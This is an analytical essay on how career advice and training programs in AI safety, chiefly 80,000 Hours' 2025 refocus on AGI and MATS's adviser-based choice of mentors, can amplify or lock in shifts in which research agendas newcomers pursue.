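# How career advice and training programs amplify changes of strategy in AI safety

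## The routes into AI safety work and why a few organizations matter

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. It is young and small, and universities offer few degrees in it. A handful of organizations, most of them nonprofits, do much of the recruiting and training instead. They publish career advice, teach introductory courses and run fellowships, which are funded programs lasting several months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. People in the field use "the pipeline" to mean the whole sequence from first hearing of AI safety to holding a job in it.

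Whoever runs a stage of the pipeline has to decide which problems deserve a newcomer's time, and these judgments change. Research in the field is divided into agendas, which are lines of work that each have their own problem, methods and senior proponents. A pivot is a change in which agendas or kinds of work the field, or an organization in it, prioritizes. A pivot by a large career advice organization or fellowship can change what hundreds of people work on in their first years, and those people may go on to train others.

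### What the work consists of

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained AI model to find out how it produces its outputs. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. Oversight researchers look for ways for people to check AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to judge unaided. Control researchers design monitoring and restrictions that would prevent serious damage even if a model were working against its operators. Researchers in the theory of agency, or "agent foundations", use mathematics and philosophy to study what it means for a system to pursue goals and when people would have good reason to trust such a system. Governance work concerns the laws, standards and institutions that regulate AI, and the technical means of enforcing them. Security work protects models, and the hardware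 they run on, against theft and tampering.

Research labels such as "interpretability" cover a wider range of work than they suggest. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, supervises newcomers at MATS, a research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. His entry in MATS's *Summer 2026* lists both reading a model's written reasoning and examining its internals among his methods, and he picks whichever suits the problem. Two fellows who worked on "interpretability" a few years apart may have done rather different work.

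MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* sorts research into seven broad tracks. The Empirical track covers interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control. The other six are theory, governance, security, strategy and forecasting, biosecurity, and "founding and field-building", which is for people who want to start organizations or training programs. Each track contains streams, which are sets of places with a particular mentor or mentoring team. A stream usually follows its mentor's agenda.

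### One newcomer's route

Suppose a software engineer becomes worried about AI in the spring of 2026. She probably starts with the career guide of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In 2025 it refocused on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). She then books a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours or a similar service, such as Probably Good or Successif. The adviser suggests a course and some fellowships.

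Over the summer she takes an online course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches the main arguments and research areas to small discussion groups. If she had been a student, she might have learned the same material in a university AI safety group.

Next she applies to join the Winter 2027 cohort of MATS. The deadline is September 6, 2026. Under MATS's timetable, she first chooses tracks, then goes through further assessment in September and chooses streams. In October and early November, mentors read the applications to their streams and rank the people they would like to work with. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants', and offers go out by mid-November. The fellowship runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, and MATS promises a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and a computing budget.

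After the twelve-week main program, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which typically starts about two weeks later. MATS (2026) estimated in January that roughly 75% of fellows continue into the extension and that it makes up about 60% of the time people spend in the program. If our engineer continues, she will finish between late October 2027 and late April 2028, a year and a half to two years after she opened the career guide.

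She then gets a job, perhaps on the safety team of an AI company such as Anthropic, at a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, or at a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists all three organizations among the employers of its former fellows.

Someone drawn to policy might instead apply to GovAI, a research organization for AI governance, where fellows each choose a topic and work on it with a supervisor. AI companies also run programs, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program. Some people skip these programs and come straight from a doctorate or an engineering job. AI companies fill many of the jobs that involve building safety measures into products with engineers they already employ, so a fellowship helps less in getting those jobs.

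### How large the programs are

MATS has run since late 2021. In January 2026 it said it had supported over 500 researchers; its website now lists 631. The Summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to that point, ran from June through August with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That year MATS also went from two fellowships a year to three by adding an autumn cohort, which runs from September 28 to December 4. The schedule is now so tight that in October 2026 mentors are choosing the next cohort while the current one is in its first weeks of research.

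Still, MATS trains a minority of the people who go through such programs. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026. That estimate is rough, because Żurek had been in the field for only four months and relied partly on her own unpublished counts. But even if all three of the year's MATS cohorts had been as large as the summer one, they would total 360 people, less than a fifth of the people she expects.

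The same people and employers turn up at several stages of the route into AI safety work. This is a better argument that a few organizations matter than head counts, which don't make the case alone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research supply mentors to MATS and also hire its graduates. In the summer cohort, one large shared stream opened with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. According to the stream's description, its fellows often end up working at those three organizations. Nanda alone has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, nearly a tenth of everyone who has been through the program. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs the introductory course, is leading a stream in the Winter 2027 cohort. Funding is concentrated too. Żurek guesses that well over half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes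 from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving.

### Why mentors' time sets a limit

AI safety fellowships and courses attract far more applicants than they can accept, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (updated in September 2026). An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions, of unclear origin, reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer cohort.

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025 and concluded that money often doesn't fix this for technical organizations. Even when an organization has the funds to hire more juniors, each senior researcher can supervise only so many before the quality of supervision drops.

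In one agent-foundations stream of the summer cohort, the default was a weekly one-hour meeting with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting. That takes six hours a week with four fellows and fourteen with twelve, not counting time spent reading drafts. Fourteen hours is about a third of a normal working week, and the mentor presumably also has research to do. Some streams in MATS's *Autumn 2026* require less time, with a single weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly, track their progress and help with stalled projects. Their support makes mentors' time more productive, but it is less clear that it can replace a senior researcher's judgment about whether a question is worth asking, which is what newcomers most need from a mentor.

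More money can draw existing researchers into mentoring or pay for more managers, but it can't quickly produce people with years of experience in a field that had very few members a decade ago. The shortage also affects fellows when they look for jobs. According to Teichman, an organization that lacks supervisors will hire only people who need little supervision, and the evidence it trusts most is having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. A fellowship provides this evidence, so mentors give fellows both a place to do research and a reference that employers believe, both of which are scarce.

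This diagnosis is uncertain. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. MATS chose the organizations, and it raises money to relieve the shortage the report describes. Some of the larger employers in the interviews had supervisors to spare but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount. A commenter on *tilmanr's Shortform* argued that the field is short of funding and paid positions, so many newly trained people would leave again because they couldn't find jobs. Żurek found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so selection standards must also limit admissions. Mentors' time seems to be one of several constraints, and probably the hardest to relieve quickly in technical research.

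### Amplification and lock-in

Because mentors are scarce, they have a good deal of influence over what newcomers study. If each stream follows its mentor's agenda, a program largely determines a cohort's research when it chooses the mentor pool, the senior researchers who will supervise that cohort. The strength of this effect varies. In a MATS stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. Fellows in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* spend their first two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal with their supervisors. A change in mentors' views therefore directly affects what fellows study in programs like the first, and has a weaker effect in GovAI's.

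Such a change can have two effects that are easy to confuse. Amplification occurs when career advice and training programs move more people toward a newly favored agenda than would have moved without them. Lock-in occurs when the field stays with an agenda after the judgment that favored it has changed, because people trained to work on that agenda remain in the field and train others.

Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 100 newcomers work on some agenda, and leading researchers then decide it is more promising than they had thought. If newcomers read the research and decided for themselves, 20 in 100 would now choose it. But the career guide recommends the agenda, the introductory course spends an extra week on it, and the largest fellowship recruits several new mentors who work on it. Together these changes raise the number to 35, and the additional 15 are the effect of amplification.

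Two years later, after a run of poor results, the same leading researchers decide that they were wrong and that about 10 in 100 was right. By then the earlier fellows have publications, colleagues and jobs in the agenda, and some have become mentors. If 25 in 100 newcomers still go into it for those reasons, lock-in accounts for the extra 15.

A pipeline could amplify changes of strategy without locking anyone in. If programs reselected their mentors for every cohort and fellows could easily switch topics, the field would shift sharply with each new opinion and shift back just as sharply. Lock-in could also occur without amplification. If the same mentors return every year, a new view may reach every reader of the career guide and still change very little, because the people it persuades apply for places that don't exist. One program can do both if it adds topics faster than it drops them.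 MATS opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building in a single round, but closing a stream means turning away a willing mentor, quite possibly one whose fellows have done well.

Amplification and lock-in are both hard to observe. When a rising share of fellows work on some agenda, many of them might have gone there anyway, and nobody records what newcomers would have done without the advice and the fellowships. If the share stays high, that could be lock-in, or the people best placed to judge may still think the agenda deserves it. Telling these apart would require knowing what the field would look like if everyone could start again with today's opinions. Neither effect is necessarily bad, since amplification puts people on the right problem sooner if the new view is correct.

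The shortage of mentors can either amplify a change of strategy or slow it. Because a program can take only about a hundred mentors, replacing twenty of them changes much of what the cohort studies. But a new agenda has few senior people, so there may not be twenty to invite, while an established agenda has former fellows ready to teach it. Hiring currently favors established agendas too. Teichman found that technical organizations strongly prefer people who can quickly run experiments within an existing agenda, although a majority of those he interviewed expected people who can open up new agendas to become more valuable within two years.

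## How career advice redirects people: 80,000 Hours' 2025 refocus on AGI

Mentors decide who gets a place in a fellowship, but career advice reaches people earlier, when many haven't yet decided to work on AI at all. On March 20, 2025, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would concentrate on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to work out how they can do the most good and then do it. Many people in the movement had relied on the organization to introduce newcomers to a range of causes, including global health, farm animals and pandemics as well as AI.

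### The announcement

80000_Hours and Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gave three reasons for the shift. (80000_Hours is the organization's forum account, and Niel Bowerman is its chief executive.) They thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before. They also thought that people could still influence how AGI turned out, because the relevant laws and norms weren't yet in place, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so. In April, 80,000 Hours published an almost identical version on its own site, titled *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*.

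Part of the evidence for the 2030 date was a forecast question on Metaculus, a site that aggregates predictions. David Mathers, a commenter on the forum, objected that an AI system could meet the question's conditions by passing a few tests and assembling a model car, yet still be unable to do a job that takes days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. He said the organization mostly used a Google DeepMind definition internally, under which AGI performs as well as at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

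80,000 Hours aimed in 2025 to develop deeper views about the biggest risks from advanced AI, explain why and how people could help, connect its users to jobs that reduce those risks, and build a faster-paced culture with more automation and more staff.

80,000 Hours also said it would do "little to no" investigation of careers in areas unrelated to AI, and it expected to release no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It would do less to build the EA community. Existing articles would stay online, but it would promote them less. It would judge new work by whether it would help AI go better, so topics other than AI could still qualify, such as engineered pandemics, which AI may make easier to cause.

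80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. The refocus kept that ranking but directed more of the organization's effort toward AI. As recently as October 2024, staff had published updates to their rankings of factory farming and climate change, so readers who disagreed with them about AI could reasonably expect more research on the problems they cared about. After March 2025, those readers could still use the old articles but would have to look elsewhere for new ones.

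### How far each service moved

80,000 Hours reaches people through several services that affect a career choice at different points. Bowerman posted tentative plans for each service on April 4, 2025. That September, 80,000 Hours published a review of 2023 to mid-2025, which described what had happened since April.

Articles mostly affect which options a reader knows about. The 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. After the refocus, the web team opened a section on AI and published articles on AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of their future. New articles therefore covered a wider range of AI problems but fewer other causes. An engineer who visits the site worried about a rogue AI system might now decide to work on governance.

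80,000 Hours made fewer changes for first-time visitors. Bowerman expected to keep sending them to the career guide, which teaches general principles for choosing a problem, though AI might come up sooner. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the edition of the guide planned with Penguin Random House for May 2026 has two new chapters on AI, covering its effects on the job market and the case for treating it as the most pressing issue. 80,000 Hours lists AI-focused career paths ahead of "other top paths" in its site menu, but still includes factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems.

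The podcast's focus shifted the most. Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast team said that only around 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 were about AI and its potentially transformative effects. Bowerman estimated that AI made up about 40% of episodes over the previous two years and expected its share to rise to about 80%, which would leave about 20% for all other topics. The podcast can interest people in problems they weren't looking for, and one commenter credited a single episode with drawing a lot of attention to insect welfare.

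80,000 Hours also launched a video program in 2025, which added a new audience rather than redirecting an old one. The program's first long video, about a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. In a hiring post the following May, Koehler (2026) put the channel's most popular video at more than 10 million. It is hard to know how much these views matter. The review suggests that people who find the podcast on YouTube might be less engaged than its other listeners.

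The job board serves people who are ready to apply. It published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024, and users clicked through to them about 960,000 times. Fewer people will hear of a vacancy if the board leaves it out. Conor Barnes, who works on the board, said the higher bar would mostly affect jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. His team would spend less time looking for these and rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell. It would treat biosecurity and nuclear security as relevant to AGI and feature the most promising roles more prominently. The board also lists fellowships, and 80,000 Hours counts places at MATS among its placements, so a change to the board can affect who applies to programs that train researchers.

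One-to-one advisers can settle people's doubts about whether a field suits them and introduce them to people who work in it. Advising changed less than the podcast because the advisers had for years chosen people partly for their interest in AI risk. The team received 9,444 applications in 2024 and held 1,317 calls. By September 2025 it had become more selective, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and had started approaching people who could contribute to AI safety soon. The site now also offers an AI career adviser that anyone can use without applying, so people the advisers would have turned down can still get personal advice, at almost no cost to the organization.

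80,000 Hours' headhunting service gives hiring managers lists of candidates, some of whom may not have been looking for a job. The refocus hardly changed the service's subject, because its small team already concentrated on AI and couldn't cover more. But using a language model to draft the lists cut the human work per search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes, and the team delivered 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, compared with a previous record of 47. By early 2026, the team was moving effort back toward searches that people run with AI assistance, because it thought a few excellent lists for top organizations were worth more than many good ones.

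The refocus therefore changed more for people still exploring than for people close to a job. Its effect on hiring should take a while to appear. The engineer in the previous section took a year and a half to two years to get from the career guide to the end of a fellowship. Someone who started the same route after hearing a podcast episode in spring 2025 would finish between about now and next spring.

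### How much influence the advice has

80,000 Hours is a common way into EA. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved, more than named any other factor. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named it, second only to personal connections. These answers predate the refocus, and they concern EA as a whole rather than AI safety. The survey also probably missed people who read the site, disliked it and left.

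Even an accurate answer to a question like this can't show what the person would have done otherwise. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in AI safety say 80,000 Hours was important to them. If 45 of the 60 would have entered the field anyway, perhaps through a friend or the news, the organization added 15 people. If only 10 would have, it added 50. The survey result is the same in both cases. Measuring amplification from the refocus would also require a comparison with the old 80,000 Hours, which already put AI first and would have sent many of the same people. Nobody has published an estimate of that difference.

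Employers' reports avoid some of these problems, since they don't depend on people's memories of their own motives. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new placements that it attributes to its job board. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of the top candidates. That share may overstate the board's influence, because a strong candidate who already wanted to work in AI safety might well have found the vacancy on the employer's own site. But placements are also undercounted, because many people never report the jobs they find. In its earlier review, 80,000 Hours thought its count could be too low by as much as a factor of three.

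Of the figures 80,000 Hours reports, those on headhunting come closest to measuring its counterfactual impact. It reported 15 cases in 2025, up to the time of the review, in which an employer hired someone whom it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. 80,000 Hours says these roles probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise, but the criteria don't quite establish that, since the employer might have hired its second choice. The person hired might also have left equally useful work. Still, 15 cases that meet a fairly strict test are better evidence of impact than a much larger number of people who clicked on a vacancy.

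Reach is a particularly poor measure of influence. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people. It cut back after its own analysis in 2025 suggested that the ads weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. This is to its credit and a reason to take its other figures seriously, although it also warned that the review was more positive than it would have been if it were longer. The advice very likely moves some people into AI safety who wouldn't have gone otherwise, but how many more it moves because of the refocus is unknown.

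### The date moved and the direction stayed

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours revised the timeline in the site version of its announcement. According to a footnote, the page referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and now refers to AGI within the next decade. The organization still considers 2030 plausible, but it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and it doesn't put more than 50% on either period. For example, a forecast of 30% by 2030, 40% for the following five years and 30% for later or never would fit.

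80,000 Hours kept its focus on AI after the change. In *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, published in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls the existential-scale problems arising from advanced AI the most pressing in the world "by a considerable margin". It also writes that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive work is likely by 2040 and could come much sooner. The organization chose 2040 as a conservative date so that the page wouldn't go stale, and it asks readers not to take the date as its current forecast.

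There is a good case that 80,000 Hours kept its focus on AGI after one of the reasons for it weakened because that reason was never essential, rather than because nobody wanted to reopen the question. 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, when most of its staff presumably expected AGI well after 2030. In 2025 it claimed only that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which it still believes. If people can influence laws and norms before AGI arrives, they can do so whether it arrives in 2029 or 2033.

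This defends ranking AI first better than it defends narrowing the focus to AI, though. The early date expected for AGI mattered to the decision to stop covering other causes, and to its timing. When commenters asked why 80,000 Hours didn't set up a separate organization for AI, Arden Koehler, who leads its web program, answered in part that this would take a lot of time and that the shift was urgent. A few extra years weaken that answer, because they leave more time to build an audience for a second site and for a student who starts with a general interest in doing good to come round to AI and train for it. 80,000 Hours had said it would revisit its priorities after 2025. On its strategy page, it repeats the case for AI but doesn't discuss whether later dates change the case for covering so little else.

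I think most of the continuity is because the strategy didn't depend on the earlier date, though some of it may be inertia. A delay of a few years is too small to distinguish the two explanations. That would take something like strong evidence that AGI is many decades away.

By then, a reversal would also be harder. One commenter who welcomed the refocus, calebp, predicted that it would make it easier to hire people who know and care a lot about AI. 80,000 Hours has since grown to 50 staff, and Koehler wrote that it wanted more people who care about making advanced AI go well. Hiring this way is sensible given the organization's goal, but it means that the people responsible for noticing when AI no longer deserves the focus are increasingly people who joined because they believed in that focus.

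### Objections and replies

Many of the critics on the forum agreed that AI was important but worried that the refocus would lose people, including some who would have ended up working on AI. The commenter zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, cited survey data in which about 30% of self-identified effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, had found effective altruism while looking for general career advice, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI careers. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and the largest part of his donations the year before had gone to AI.

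Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped to gain other readers, such as older people who respond to urgency, and argued that a smaller audience could still achieve more because people differ so much in how much good their careers do. Her argument could be right, but the traffic figures aren't enough to test it. Website visits fell in 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributes mainly to its cuts in marketing.

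Noah Birnbaum, who helps run the EA group at the University of Chicago, said his group had been ending its introductory program by encouraging students to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, but would probably stop because of the refocus. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested offering students several advising services and explaining the organization's focus to them. Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, thought the change was an improvement because 80,000 Hours was now being honest about where its advice led, rather than only appearing open.

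Nanda seems right about honesty, but Birnbaum's point affects how much career advice amplifies a change of strategy. If organizers refer only students who are already interested in AI to the refocused advice, it will speed up careers that were already heading toward AI safety but redirect fewer other people into the field.

Other critics worried about the causes 80,000 Hours was leaving. Rockwell, whose comment was among the most popular in the discussion, wanted the AI work to go into a spinoff while the original organization kept its broad approach. She thought smaller projects couldn't quickly replace its thirteen years of reputation and search traffic. She also argued from the organization's own premises that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whatever they think about AI.

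Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that it had considered a separate website and might still create one, but the real question was how to use its existing staff and audience. He agreed about nuclear and biological risks and said that work on them counted under the new strategy where it mattered for a world with rapidly advancing AI. When another commenter asked about spinning out the non-AI work instead, he said there was no separate part of the organization to spin out, since the refocus continued a direction it had followed for years.

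Other organizations did not fill the gap right away. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, wanted cause-neutral career services to exist but said his organization wasn't the right place for them at the time. He pointed to Probably Good, which had just announced that it was restarting its advising. More notice might have helped, as BiologyTranslated's *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI* argued. The writer, who had moved from clinical medicine toward biosecurity with help from 80,000 Hours, complained that the change came without public warning or consultation and left other organizations no time to prepare. Fenwick had said that one purpose of announcing the strategy publicly was to let others coordinate around it, but that helps only after the decision, and the complaint was about the months before it.

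Håkon Harnes raised the risk that 80,000 Hours' reputation could suffer if AI stalls at an impressive but not transformative level. Koehler conceded that it might. She said this outcome would probably be worse for the organization's impact but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having shared its uncertain views at the time. Geoffrey Miller thought the new strategy was too comfortable with AI. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well, wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop it, and said the organization had done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies. Koehler was less pessimistic about AGI and doubted that the whole world would stop developing it, though she considered research on how a pause could work to be within scope. The refocus on AGI therefore leaves a large disagreement about what newcomers should do.

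80,000 Hours' reply to objections was weakest on how the strategy would end. In the announcement, it said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach and was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. An anonymous commenter asked when it would identify these signs, whether it would publish them for feedback, and how likely it thought the decision was to be a mistake. A few days later another commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours publicly commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if annual investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if progress slowed so much that models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Staff had not answered either commenter by early April.

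Fenwick wrote that 80,000 Hours would watch its own performance, look for unexpected downsides and check whether events matched its expectations. On its 2026 strategy page, the organization writes that it is cause-neutral and would change its strategy if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem, but it doesn't name any observation that would change its view.

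There are decent reasons not to adopt the precommitment as untanglerfish worded it. Investment could collapse for financial reasons while the danger remained. A system can pass a benchmark without being AGI, which is the same defect Mathers found in the Metaculus question. The 2030 date is also late, because someone who opens the career guide today could be in a job by 2028, and several more cohorts would have trained before the condition was checked.

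But 80,000 Hours could have published its warning signs without promising to act on them automatically. If a later expected date for AGI had been on the list, the organization would have needed to explain publicly, after the revision in early 2026, why the narrower focus still made sense. Instead, readers can't tell whether the staff reconsidered that focus and decided to keep it, or never reconsidered it.

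## How mentors are chosen, and the research on offer with them

A reader whom 80,000 Hours persuades to go into AI safety research still needs somewhere to do it. At MATS, the research on offer depends on which mentors the program has accepted for that cohort. MATS calls its way of choosing mentors a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, the advisers rate mentor applicants, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. Staff have some say at every step.

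MATS introduced a formal board of advisers for its January to March 2025 cohort (called either Winter 2024–25 or Winter 2025). A year earlier, its executives had reviewed would-be mentors themselves. They asked experts they trusted, but also made their own estimates of how much an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, how much the field would learn from trying it, and what the mentor would do otherwise. They worried that taking too many mentors of one kind could unintentionally change the makeup of the field, because a cohort of about 60 fellows was large next to a field of roughly 500 technical researchers.

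With advisers, staff don't have to be experts in every branch of AI safety, and funders have more reason to trust the choice of mentors. But the program is still just as large relative to the field, so if most advisers are wrong about an agenda, a whole cohort will reflect the mistake.

### The advisers

For the Winter 2024–25 MATS program, 87 people applied to mentor. Together they asked for about 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have 80 places. Staff listed around 100 possible advisers, cut the list to about 30, and invited those. The twelve who were available came from research nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

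Current opinion affects who is invited to advise, before any ratings are made. A popular agenda attracts senior researchers, who are the people staff think of inviting. Six of the twelve advisers worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, and only one on agent foundations. Many worked in more than one area.

The results don't suggest that advisers favored their own agendas. Interpretability had as many advisers as any area but the lowest acceptance rate, with 7 of 24 applicants getting in, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. Perhaps advisers are hardest on work they know well. But MATS staff had already decided after the previous winter's cohort that they wanted a smaller share of interpretability, so both the ratings and that decision may have lowered the rate.

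### Whether to name them

MATS's published account of the process gave the advisers' fields and types of employer but not their names. A commenter objected that nobody could judge the process from these facts, because an adviser's interest in control or experience at a leading AI company is little evidence of good judgment. With names, outsiders could judge for themselves and would know whom to hold responsible.

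MATS answered that it had promised not to reveal advisers' identities without their consent, and that people give more honest ratings when they don't fear a backlash, as in anonymous peer review. This is a serious point in such a small field, where an adviser may be rating a former colleague or a future employer. The commenter replied that reviewers weren't anonymous for most of the history of science, and that anonymous peer review doesn't have a great record. The commenter also suggested letting each adviser choose whether to be named. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, only a minority of the people who recommend grants had made their identities public, but even those few names helped.

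MATS later did roughly this. It named ten of the twelve advisers, and the other two asked not to be named. Five of the ten lead or do technical research at well-known organizations: Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, Ethan Perez at Anthropic, Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, Marius Hobbhahn at Apollo Research and Lee Sharkey at Goodfire. The other five were Michael Aird, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond and Alex Lawsen. The same ten advised again for Summer 2025, and MATS named five people who joined them: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas.

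The need for candor is mainly a reason to keep individual ratings private, which MATS still does. A rejected applicant who reads the list doesn't learn what Nanda thought of her. Some areas had only one or two advisers, and advisers mostly rated people whose research they knew, so an applicant in one of those areas might be able to guess, but that seems a minor drawback.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, named five of the ten advisers (Hobbhahn, Nanda, Perez, Sharkey and Shlegeris) when he listed MATS mentors in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. MATS describes the board as independent, and it may well be independent of the staff, but it overlaps a good deal with the mentor pool. MATS required advisers to declare conflicts of interest and ignored any ratings they gave themselves, which stops advisers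 from voting themselves in. Even if every adviser is honest, the overlap could still contribute to lock-in, because people who already teach an agenda help decide who teaches next.

### From ratings to places

Nearly every application got at least three reviews, and the median was four. Each adviser could give an overall rating from 1 to 10, say how confident they were in it, and recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows. Staff mainly used the average ratings, allowing for confidence and conflicts of interest. As a rule of thumb, they accepted anyone rated 7 or higher, then took some people rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.

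With a cut-off like this, a small change of opinion can change the mentor pool a lot. Suppose five applicants in one agenda have average ratings of 8.2, 7.9, 7.5, 7.3 and 7.1, and all get in because the cut-off is 7. If advisers become slightly less keen on the agenda and take half a point off each rating, only the first three still get in, and the agenda loses two of its five mentors. This happens mainly when an agenda's ratings fall relative to the others. If advisers had rated every agenda lower, the effect would have been smaller, because MATS set its cut-offs partly to fill 80 places and could have lowered them.

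Averaging also puts applicants at a disadvantage when experts disagree about them. Someone rated 9 by two experts and 4 by two others averages 6.5 and misses the cutoff, while someone rated 7 by all four gets in. Experts are especially likely to disagree about new or unpopular agendas.

The ratings are also hard to interpret, because one number has to cover the promise of the agenda, the applicant's ability as a researcher and their skill as a mentor. If an applicant gets a 6, the advisers may doubt the research or may think the person would supervise badly. Their written notes could settle this, but some advisers wrote none, and staff used the notes mainly for borderline cases. One critic of MATS has a more basic objection, that people who do good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field.

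MATS had two protections for unpopular research. In some neglected areas, staff paid special attention to ratings from advisers who specialized in those areas. They also used the ratings band from 5 to 7 partly to correct for biases they suspected in their sample of advisers.

The band also lets staff consider how mentors fit together. MATS has said it wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets", meaning a range of agendas wide enough that some would still help if others failed. The value of one mentor therefore depends on who else is chosen. A tenth interpretability mentor probably adds less than the first mentor in another promising area. Advisers rate applicants one at a time, so MATS staff have to consider the list as a whole.

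Specialist advisers protect unpopular agendas less than it might seem. There was only one agent-foundations adviser, and almost every application got at least three reviews, so most of the ratings for an agent-foundations applicant came from people outside the area. If that adviser had a conflict of interest, which is quite likely in an area where most people know each other, no specialist's rating counted. The band from 5 to 7 is more reliable protection, but staff decide which areas are neglected and who in the band gets in. An unpopular agenda therefore depends heavily on the staff's judgment, which the advisers were partly meant to replace.

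After choosing the mentors, staff decided how many fellows each one could take. They used the advisers' ratings and recommendations again, along with ratings from research managers and former fellows for mentors who had taught at MATS before. A high rating can therefore help a mentor get in and then get more places. In that cohort, interpretability had 18% of the mentors and 23% of the fellows, while governance had 16% of the mentors and 10% of the fellows. Advisers' enthusiasm may explain the difference, but mentors also differ in how many fellows they want.

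Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so staff gave more places to other mentors and accepted people from a waiting list. They also let in one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. The cohort ended up with 77 fellows.

### A larger committee in 2026

By January 2026, MATS was surveying a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the committee's ratings are the main influence on which tracks get places. MATS then adds some diversity picks and minimum numbers, because it thinks the committee may be biased. A larger committee should include more specialists, and one person's enthusiasm will matter less. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so a change in the committee's opinion can also affect the mentor pool sooner.

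Kidd compared MATS to an index fund, meaning that it spreads its bets across many theories of change (accounts of how a piece of work is supposed to reduce the risk). But most index funds hold more of a company when investors value it more highly. A mentor pool based on experts' ratings similarly follows expert opinion, and the cut-off makes it more extreme, since an agenda that experts like a little may get nothing. If MATS wants a portfolio that would still be useful if the experts were wrong, it has to include some research they don't rate highly. How much it includes depends on the diversity picks and minimums, and Kidd didn't say how large these are.

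MATS lets the committee's ratings stand for governance. Kidd said the committee has historically rated governance researchers relatively low, although many of its members work on governance. He thinks governance research is harder to do well, and that it is often harder to see what to do with the results. Governance had stayed at around 10% of the program for two years. MATS hasn't felt a need to raise that share, partly because GovAI, RAND, the Horizon Fellowship and others already train people for governance work.

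This is a reasonable division of labor as long as the other programs have room. But a newcomer who cares most about governance is better off looking elsewhere, and MATS would be slow to notice if its committee were wrong about the field. Other explanations for the ratings are also possible besides Kidd's. If technical researchers on the committee rate governance applicants too, some of the low marks may come from people who don't know the work well. Kidd's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, who has donated to MATS and runs a podcast that MATS sponsors, didn't press him on this.

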